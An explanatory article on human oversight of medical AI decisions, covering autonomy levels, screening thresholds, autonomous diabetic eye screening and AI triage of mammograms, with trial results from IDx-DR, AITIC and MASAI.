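# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decisions in medicine, from low-risk screening to intensive care triage

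## What it means for an AI to decide and for a person to stay in the loop

Human-in-the-loop requirements in medicine require a person to approve an AI system's output before it affects a patient. Some come from legislation and some from professional bodies or hospitals. Others persist because nobody has yet shown that a system is safe without them. AI systems already make some medical decisions without a clinician reviewing each case, and the debate is about which decisions can be made this way.

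Routine eye screening is near the low-risk end of the range. Screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who need further examination. A clinic photographs the back of a patient's eye, software analyzes the photograph and finds no disease, and the patient goes home until the next appointment. If the software is wrong, the disease may advance until someone has a chance to spot it in a later photograph.

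Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed for three patients who might need it. A doctor has to perform triage, which means ranking patients by urgency or expected benefit when the unit cannot treat them all at once. Wrongly refusing a patient the bed can kill them within hours, and the family may demand a reason. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the ranking was right, because a patient who died on the ward might also have died in intensive care.

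Software can output "no disease" for the photograph and a predicted chance of survival for each of the three patients. The important difference between the two situations is what happens between the output and the patient's care.

### Approval, monitoring and authority

"Human-in-the-loop", the usual term for a person's role in AI decisions, is "widely endorsed but poorly defined", according to the *Proposed Policy Positions* of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). AMIA splits the term into four loops, covering the design of a tool, its use with patients, the institution's decision to deploy it and the monitoring that follows. The narrower sense of the term covers only the tool's use, where decisions about individual patients are made.

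Human-in-the-loop here means that a person must approve each case before the AI's output takes effect. An autonomous decision takes effect without that approval, as with the cleared eye photograph. Human-on-the-loop means that the AI acts while a person monitors it and can intervene or review afterwards. Such a decision is still autonomous, because the person can catch a mistake only after the AI has acted.

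When a person reviews an AI's action only after it happens, the harm from a mistake depends on the delay. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter written for leaders of academic medical centres, gives the example of software that asks insurers to approve a treatment. A mistaken request reaches the insurer's computers before anyone at the hospital reviews it. The terms for human oversight are also easy to confuse. The chapter defines human-in-the-loop as approval of each action, but its own diagram applies that label to an inbox-sorting tool whose only supervision is "periodic review".

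Draft legislation in Utah draws the line more sharply. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted the text on 24 November 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its definition of "meaningful review". A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft then rules out five practices:

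- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork;
- releasing every output by default, with the clinician able only to block it;
- review by a clinician whose caseload, time or information does not allow a real judgement of the case.

Sampling, late checks and arrangements that let the AI go ahead unless someone stops it are all human-on-the-loop, whatever a hospital calls them. Form-checking and overloaded review fail differently, because a person may formally complete the loop by approving every case without judging the patient.

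Human authority means that a named person makes the decision and has the information, time and power to decide against the AI. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a clinician who clicks "approve" on an AI-generated order in under five seconds. The clinician has the power to refuse but has not taken the time to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, makes such clicks more likely.

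A person can also be in the loop for every alert but lack the power to reject one alone. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in one of her patients. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once a patient was flagged. She could do that on her own, but she needed a physician's approval to override it.

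Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced the same problem in an emergency department. A sepsis alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that so much fluid might flood her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert. Scientific American reported the case, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes it. Hart had examined the patient and had a reason to object, but the protocol made no allowance for his objection. That would be a gap in his authority even if the alert had been right.

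In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software, such as a hospital record system) and related tools. They argue for distinguishing between what the system does, who may determine or interrupt a course of care, and who must explain and remedy a failure. They also argue that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer has any authority. The person overseeing the system needs information, time, competence, independence, a view of what the system is doing and a practical way to stop it. The researchers raise the concern that nurses could be held responsible for outputs they lack the means to control, but they don't present this as a finding. None of the 28 reports tested what happens to responsibility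 after an AI error.

### Five levels, and the step where approval disappears

These terms describe the person's position. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) instead propose a five-level scale for the system, from A0 to A4, based on what the AI may carry out and whose permission it needs.

One blood test can illustrate all five. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, so patients who take it need a regular test called the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly their blood clots.

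| Level | What the system does about the INR test | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Displays past results and the date of the last one | Notices that a test is due and orders it |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a test this week | Takes or ignores the advice, and writes any order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a complete order, ready to send | Reads the order and releases it; until then the laboratory receives nothing |
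| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the order itself for patients who meet the conditions of a protocol, and refers the others | Approves the protocol in advance, and may see this patient's order afterwards |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Sets the testing interval, changes it as results arrive, and carries on for months | Sets the aims and supervises the overall course |

Liu and Liu name two boundaries on this scale. One is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that it can execute, and the clinician clicks to authorise an order instead of writing it. Their definition of A2 requires this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a hospital's clinicians release orders without reading them, its system is arguably not A2 but something nearer to A3, even though a clinician still signs off on each order.

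The larger change comes between A2 and A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Delegation means permitting an AI system to act alone on a defined set of cases under stated conditions, so from A3 onwards no one has to authorise each case at the time. People instead decide on a protocol weeks or months earlier, for patients they may never have met. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, favour an arrangement of this kind, in which the AI acts alone on a defined subset of cases and supports clinicians on the rest. El Arab and colleagues use "task allocation" instead of "delegation", because "delegation" already has a professional and regulatory meaning in nursing and they do not want to imply that a machine can take over a nurse's accountability.

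Other frameworks draw the line at the same point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses its own numbering, L0 to L5, and treats the move from advice to delegated execution, at its Level 3, as the critical transition. The broad review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval from placing an order autonomously. This agreement among people who design classifications is not evidence about safety. Liu and Liu themselves want independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system.

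A level applies to a pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. One anticoagulation program could sit at A0 when it displays results, at A3 when it reschedules tests and at A2 when it proposes a new dose. Suppose two clinics install the same program. In one, a prepared order waits for a doctor to release it, while in the other it goes out after an hour unless a doctor cancels it. The first clinic is at A2 and the second at A3, even though the doctors may look at identical screens. Nobody can therefore check a vendor's statement that its product "keeps a human in the loop" without seeing how the hospital has set it up. In research on medical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines autonomy as bounded and specific to a task.

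AI tools with the same level of autonomy can pose different risks. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for people joining a trial. Two tools could produce these documents with equal independence, but a mistake in the consent explanation would matter far more. Proposals that sort medical AI into risk tiers therefore have to weigh the consequences of an action as well as its autonomy.

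Even a minor action can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from the protocol. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical warfarin patient who is travelling when an INR test falls due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, an AI agent postpones the test briefly, continues the current dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task could delete the only reminder, and the postponed test may never happen if no named person is responsible for it. Case-by-case approval gives a person a reason to look at the patient's record and, almost incidentally, a chance to notice that something has been left undone. A right to override the agent is little help if nobody looks until it is too late to correct the problem.

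Permission mapping and data minimisation turn these distinctions into settings on a real system. Permission mapping means listing each action a system could take and whether it may do so alone, only with approval, or never. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes a similar scheme, sorting actions into those that run automatically, those that need a clinician's confirmation and those that the system must escalate. Data minimisation means giving a system only the personal data its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

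### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Whether an AI may act alone usually depends on a threshold. Much diagnostic software gives each case a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the threshold is the score at which its output changes from one action to another, such as from "clear" to "refer".

At a given threshold, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For example, a screening programme might test 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, with software that scores each image from 0 to 100 and flags everyone at or above the threshold.

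| Threshold | Ill people flagged | Healthy people cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 48 of 50 | 760 of 950 | 96% | 80% |

At a threshold of 50, the software misses five ill people and raises 95 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 30 cuts the misses to two but doubles the false alarms to 190. Both rows use the same software and images.

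Suppose the programme now lets the software clear people without human review and sends everyone it flags to a specialist. With the threshold at 50, the software clears 860 people, five of them ill, and the specialist sees 140. At 30, it clears 762, two of them ill, and the specialist sees 238. The threshold therefore determines both how many patients the specialist sees and how many ill patients are cleared without human review. Because the disease is uncommon, most of the people the specialist sees are healthy at either threshold (95 of the 140, or 190 of the 238).

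Which threshold is better depends on the percentages, but also on how much harm a missed case does before the next test, what a healthy person goes through after a false alarm, and how many specialists the programme has. Someone has to weigh these factors before the software reads its first image, and at A3 that choice replaces a judgement on each patient.

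## Diabetic eye screening: a device authorised to decide without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

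Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can destroy sight, but its early stages often cause no symptoms. Guidelines therefore recommend an eye examination every year. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, only 50–60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, had the yearly examination. The figure was 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income urban populations. Without automated screening, many patients would therefore not be examined.

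### From the camera to the result

The FDA's decision summary, available through Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the device to adults with diabetes who have no visual symptoms and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. People whose vision is already blurred need to see an eye doctor instead.

1. A nurse or assistant takes two photographs of each eye with one specified camera, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Operators need no experience of eye photography, and in the trial their training took four hours.
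2. An algorithm checks whether the photographs cover the right area and are sharp and well exposed. In the trial, operators made up to three attempts, then widened the patient's pupils with drops and made up to three more.
3. A second algorithm looks for specific signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result within seconds.
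4. The patient's doctor receives the result and advises the patient on what to do next.

The device can give only two results, which ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) quotes as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If the photographs are still too poor, the device gives no result, and the FDA's instructions are to retest the patient immediately or refer them. A patient whose eyes cannot be photographed well even with drops may have a cataract or advanced retinopathy, so a failed test is itself a reason for a person to examine the eyes.

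The doctor in step 4 passes the result on but doesn't read the photographs, and most family doctors would struggle to read them. A negative result is therefore an autonomous decision, rated A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

### The trial and the FDA's reasoning

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices in 2017. After clinic staff had used the device, a certified photographer took a more thorough set of pictures, including a scan of retinal thickness and three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the device's images. Three expert readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the device's result. The device therefore had to match grades based on more of the eye than its own images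 showed.

Both the device and the experts reached a result for 819 participants:

| Experts' grading | Device: refer | Device: negative |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| None or mild (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The researchers recruited extra high-risk patients partway through the trial. After adjusting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The device gave a result for 96.1% of the participants whom the experts could grade. IDx funded the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the trial ended.

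The sensitivity estimate was above the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. In the researchers' worst case, where every missing expert grading counted against the device, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Most of the disease the device missed was at the milder end of the referable range. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed three of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

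The FDA accepted such misses because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a missed patient would have another chance at the next screening, and some would see an eye doctor in the meantime. A false alarm would lead to an eye examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway.

This reasoning depends on patients coming back the next year, when the disease may have advanced enough to be easier to see. In a separate test, 24 people went through the whole process ten times, and the result never changed for 23 of them, so repeating the photographs the next day would catch few missed patients.

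### Accuracy in ordinary clinics

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, photographing their eyes without using drops to widen the pupils. A third of the patients got no result. Among the rest, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 83%.

The paper also gives a sensitivity of 53% for all patients, counting every ill patient without a result as a miss. Its percentages imply that 313 patients had more than mild retinopathy, of whom the software flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If the clinic followed the American rule and referred every patient without a result, it would refer 295 of the 313, or 94%, but it would make 900 referrals in total among 1,716 patients. Pupil-dilating drops would probably have reduced that number, since nearly a quarter of participants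 in the American trial needed them to get a result.

The same researchers also tested RetCAD, a second system, which scores retinopathy from 0 to 5. At the manufacturer's threshold, it missed 13 patients with severe disease. When the researchers instead referred everyone scoring above 0.1, it missed two, but referrals rose from 369 to 766. They chose the new threshold using the same patients on whom they tested it, so it may work less well with other patients.

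Two other autonomous systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have FDA clearance. For EyeArt, Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports a pooled sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 81% across 17 studies and 162,695 examinations. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated AEYE-DS in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for its manufacturer. AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye from a portable camera. According to a company statement in Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, it automatically alerts the ophthalmology department when it finds disease.

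Independent comparisons are more useful than each company's own trial because they test every system on the same photographs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* summarises two. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) ran eight on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. For the most dangerous form of retinopathy, sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.5%, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who normally look first. But the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, so a system could catch nearly all the dangerous disease and still save the graders little work.

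National programmes have mostly kept people more involved in grading. In the model that researchers evaluated in England, software reads the images first, then human graders examine everything it flags and a sample of what it clears. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, and Singapore uses a partly automated system. A prospective study in Thailand's national programme covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening retinopathy, comparable to the results of retina specialists.

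### Few patients get the test, and fewer reach a specialist

American clinics have been slow to use these devices. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of health records covering nearly five million people with diabetes. Only 0.09% had received AI screening, and the yearly rate barely changed between 2021 and 2023. The records don't represent the whole country and are now three years old. Still, *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, from December 2025, estimates that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit.

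A correct referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient attends the follow-up. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend follow-up after AI-assisted screening. The studies varied widely, and the researchers rate the evidence as low-certainty. The table lists three of the six studies alongside a newer Tanzanian trial of 2,378 people, reported in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

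| Study | Comparison | Attended after AI screening | Attended in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS trial, young people, US | AI test at the diabetes visit, against referring everyone | 64% | 22% |
| Dow and colleagues, US | AI, against remote human reading | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| Rwandan trial | AI result at once, against a result after 3–5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Tanzanian trial | AI-supported, against standard screening | 35.9% | 18.2% |

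The ACCESS figures somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. The 64% is 16 of 25 patients who had just learned that something might be wrong with their eyes, while the 22% is 18 of 83 who had only been told they should have a check-up. The Rwandan trial tests the effect of speed more cleanly, since the AI assessed everyone and only the timing of the results differed. An immediate result seems to help, but a human grader on site could in principle provide one too.

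Even so, nearly two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist after AI-supported screening had not seen one within eight weeks. That weakens the safety argument for autonomy, which depends on a person examining each flagged patient. It isn't a reason to prefer the older arrangement, though, because even fewer patients saw a specialist under it.

### Who answers for an error

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the device in its contracts, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as an "innovative but exceptional arrangement". The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, argued in its 2019 policy on AI that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. In its view, they must therefore accept that liability, for example through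 insurance and in their agreements with users.

The case for this is that a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph has no practical way to catch the device's mistake. Holding that doctor responsible would create the problem that El Arab and colleagues fear for nurses. But a contract between a company and a clinic settles only part of the question of responsibility. If a nurse photographs the wrong patient, or a doctor never passes on a positive result, the algorithm has worked correctly and the clinic is presumably responsible.

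### What the device overlooks, and in whom

An eye doctor examining someone with diabetes can also notice glaucoma or macular degeneration, which IDx-DR does not look for. In the trial, the device referred five of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants may have had glaucoma and not been referred. They argue that the benefit of early detection is well established for retinopathy but not for these other diseases.

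The FDA warns that patients should still see an eye doctor for glaucoma screening. But the people who gain most from the device are those who weren't seeing an eye doctor, and they may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. They are still better off than with no test, provided someone explains how little a negative result rules out.

The device may also work less well for some groups. The trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy, but with 198 ill participants it could have missed modest differences. Black participants made up 28% of those with a full set of results and 47% of the 73 without, although the paper reports no significant difference by race. Over half of those 73 lacked an expert grading, so the device alone can't explain the gap. The London comparison is stronger evidence because Rudnicka and colleagues designed it to compare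 ethnic groups. Each system's performance typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. That result covers only eight systems in one programme, so a hospital buying a different system would need figures for that system.

### Why autonomy was acceptable here

IDx-DR makes one narrow screening decision and does not decide treatment. In CRST (2026), Ianchulev, who also worked on the AEYE-DS studies, argues that retinopathy was an ideal starting point because screening already relied on standardised photographs and an established grading scale. Experts can therefore grade the same eye on the same day and count the device's mistakes, a check that is not possible in intensive care triage.

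After referral, a specialist should examine everyone the device flags or can't assess, so only its negative results go unreviewed, as when software clears mammograms. Repeat screening gives patients it wrongly clears another chance to have their disease detected.

Screening for diabetic eye disease poses a narrow question that can be answered from a photograph, but specialist appointments and return visits depend on the local health service. The long-standing Wilson and Jungner criteria for screening, which Retinal Physician applies to these systems, require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place before screening begins. The case for letting the software act alone is much weaker at a clinic with no ophthalmologist within reach, even if the software is just as accurate there.

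## Breast screening: clearing low-risk mammograms that no radiologist reads

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without seeing each other's assessment, and a further discussion settles disagreements. Software that cleared mammograms on its own would therefore replace two specialists, whereas software that screens for diabetic eye disease often reaches patients whom nobody would otherwise have examined.

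Letting AI clear low-risk mammograms is attractive because radiologists find no cancer in nearly all the examinations they read. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that radiologists in Norway's programme found cancer in only 0.63% of examinations in 2024. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an early Swedish simulation on mammograms from more than 7,000 women, in which radiologists could have skipped more than 60% of the examinations without missing a cancer. A Spanish trial called AITIC has since tested this approach on women as they came in for screening.

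### Two strategies for every woman

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices through the breast.

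OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a procedure in which two radiologists read each examination as usual, without AI, while a commercial program called Transpara assigned it a risk category from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations in categories 1 to 7 counted as normal without being read by a radiologist, and two radiologists read those in categories 8 to 10 with the software's help.

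In this paired design, each woman serves as her own comparison, so the strategies could differ only in how the same images were read, not through chance differences between two groups of women. The design also protected participants, because a woman still had further tests if the software cleared her examination but a standard reader saw something suspicious. AITIC therefore measured what would have happened if the software had decided alone, without sending any woman home on its result alone.

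| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled for more tests | about 1,501 (4.8%) | about 1,723 (5.5%) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the 5% relative increase that the researchers had set beforehand as the acceptable limit. The recall counts in the table, calculated from the published percentages, imply that 222 more women were called back for tests, of whom 192 did not have cancer. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

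### The 11 cancers in unread examinations

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, only the AI strategy found 54, and only standard reading found 24. The AI strategy therefore found 30 more cancers than standard reading, or just under one more per 1,000 women.

All 54 additional cancers were among the 11,384 examinations that two radiologists read with the software's help, so the gain came from that help. AITIC also used the software to clear examinations that no radiologist read, which produced most of the saving in time but could only lose cancers. A programme in which radiologists read every examination with the same help might have found the 54 and most of the cancers in the cleared group too.

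The cleared group of 19,917 included 11 known cancers, or 0.55 per 1,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.0 per 1,000. The examinations that radiologists did read contained the other 241 cancers, or 21 per 1,000, so the software separated the two groups well.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The figure of 11 leaves out 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed even though radiologists read those examinations with the software's help. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy by a wide margin.

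To decide whether examinations can be left unread, though, it is better to compare the 11 cancers with the time it would take to find them. Double reading of the cleared group took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. At one minute per reading, the figure Hovda and colleagues use for Norway, that is 664 hours of radiologists' time, or 60 hours per cancer. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, so the figure in Córdoba was probably higher. Hovda and colleagues also allow an hour for each recall, and at that rate the 222 extra recalls would offset a third of the 664 hours saved.

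Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The workload reductions for each type of imaging imply that the software cleared about 10,760 mammograms and 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations, so it missed about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms and 1.0 per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. Eleven cases are few, but a split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It may be because radiologists can see faint cancers on tomosynthesis that would be invisible on an ordinary mammogram. Both strategies would have missed such a cancer on a mammogram, so the trial wouldn't have counted it as a miss.

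The gain in detection, by contrast, came almost entirely from ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000, accounting for about 28 of the 30 additional cancers. With tomosynthesis, detection stayed roughly level. A clinic that uses tomosynthesis could therefore expect much less reading but no clear gain in detection to offset the misses. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want more studies of AI in tomosynthesis.

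Eleven is also a minimum, because it counts only the cancers that standard reading caught. Both strategies will have missed others that were found as interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening appointments. A woman in Córdoba whose cancer the software missed would wait two years for her next routine examination, or three in the United Kingdom. A missed case of diabetic retinopathy can normally be caught at the next screening after one year.

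### Moving the threshold

A programme could choose to clear fewer or more categories than 1 to 7. The table is based on a hypothetical 100,000 examinations containing 800 detectable cancers, close to the rate in Córdoba. The middle row applies AITIC's results, and the figures in the other two rows are invented to show the general pattern.

| Categories cleared | Examinations cleared | Readings saved | Cancers missed | Missed per 1,000 cleared |
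|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 45,000 | 90,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 7 | 63,600 | 127,200 | 35 | 0.55 |
| 1 to 8 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 80 | 1.1 |

The miss rate of 1.1 per 1,000 in the last row is an average over all the cleared examinations, most of which are very safe to clear. Moving from the middle row to the last adds 11,400 examinations with 45 cancers among them, or about 4 per 1,000, which is half the rate in the whole screened population. This step saves only about 500 readings for each cancer missed, compared with 7,500 in the first row. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore look at the last group of examinations added, since the average can stay low even when clearing that group misses too many cancers for the readings it saves.

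Other studies have found different trade-offs. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the cleared group contained 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found (11 of 198), and the reduction in reading was slightly smaller. At a medical conference, Vejborg (2026) presented a Danish simulation on 114,421 examinations that also counted interval cancers. An AI-based protocol had a sensitivity of 69.7% against 70.8% for radiologists, and a specificity of 98.6% against 98.1%. It would have found about 12 fewer of the 1,118 cancers and raised roughly 500 fewer false alarms.

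A programme can't easily check its threshold by having radiologists re-read a small sample of the mammograms the software cleared. At AITIC's miss rate, a sample of 1,000 would more often than not contain no missed cancers, and a sample of 18,000 would contain about ten. Checking which of the cleared women were later diagnosed with cancer would reveal more, but only after a year or two. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues as saying that a programme would need automated image quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before leaving examinations unread.

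### MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI triage more cautiously. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) presented its full results in The Lancet in January. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and low-risk ones to one, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

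| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection was 29% higher with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading workload. Each woman was screened with only one of the two strategies, so the researchers could compare the groups' later outcomes, which AITIC's design does not allow.

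ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction. The confidence interval, which epocrates gives, runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did so, but it did not establish that interval cancers fell. The counts of aggressive interval cancers (43 against 59) are encouraging, although they are small.

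Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. If every additional cancer had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Many of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed a couple of years earlier. Some might never have caused any trouble. The AI group's higher sensitivity partly reflects those cancers too, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

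A person approved every negative result in MASAI, so the trial is evidence for screening that uses fewer people but keeps a human in the loop. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The protection given by the one remaining radiologist is harder to estimate. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the cancers in AITIC's cleared group, which must mean ten of the 11, were noticed by only one of the two standard readers. If a single radiologist had read the cleared examinations, and was equally likely to be the reader who noticed each cancer or the one who didn't, they would have found about six of the 11. A radiologist who knew the software's rating might have found fewer because of automation bias.

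### Deaths, overdiagnosis and other hospitals

Neither trial measured deaths from breast cancer, which screening aims to reduce. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which mammographic screening lowered these deaths by about 20–40% among the women invited. Nobody yet knows whether using AI lowers them further.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients. The AI strategy in AITIC found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. These percentages imply that about 16 of the 30 additional cancers were invasive and 14 were in situ. Some carcinomas in situ would never become dangerous, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so women may have surgery they don't need. However, the invasive cancers that the AI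 strategy found were more often small and confined to the breast, and treatment tends to work best on such cancers.

Both trials also come from narrow settings. AITIC ran in one Spanish screening unit with one version of one program. MASAI ran in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and its researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms by itself, covering 1.2 million examinations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average accuracy was 0.89, but the expected result in a new setting ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that a programme must test the software on its own patients before using it, and that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Their search stopped at the end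 of 2025, just before the AITIC paper and MASAI's full results came out.

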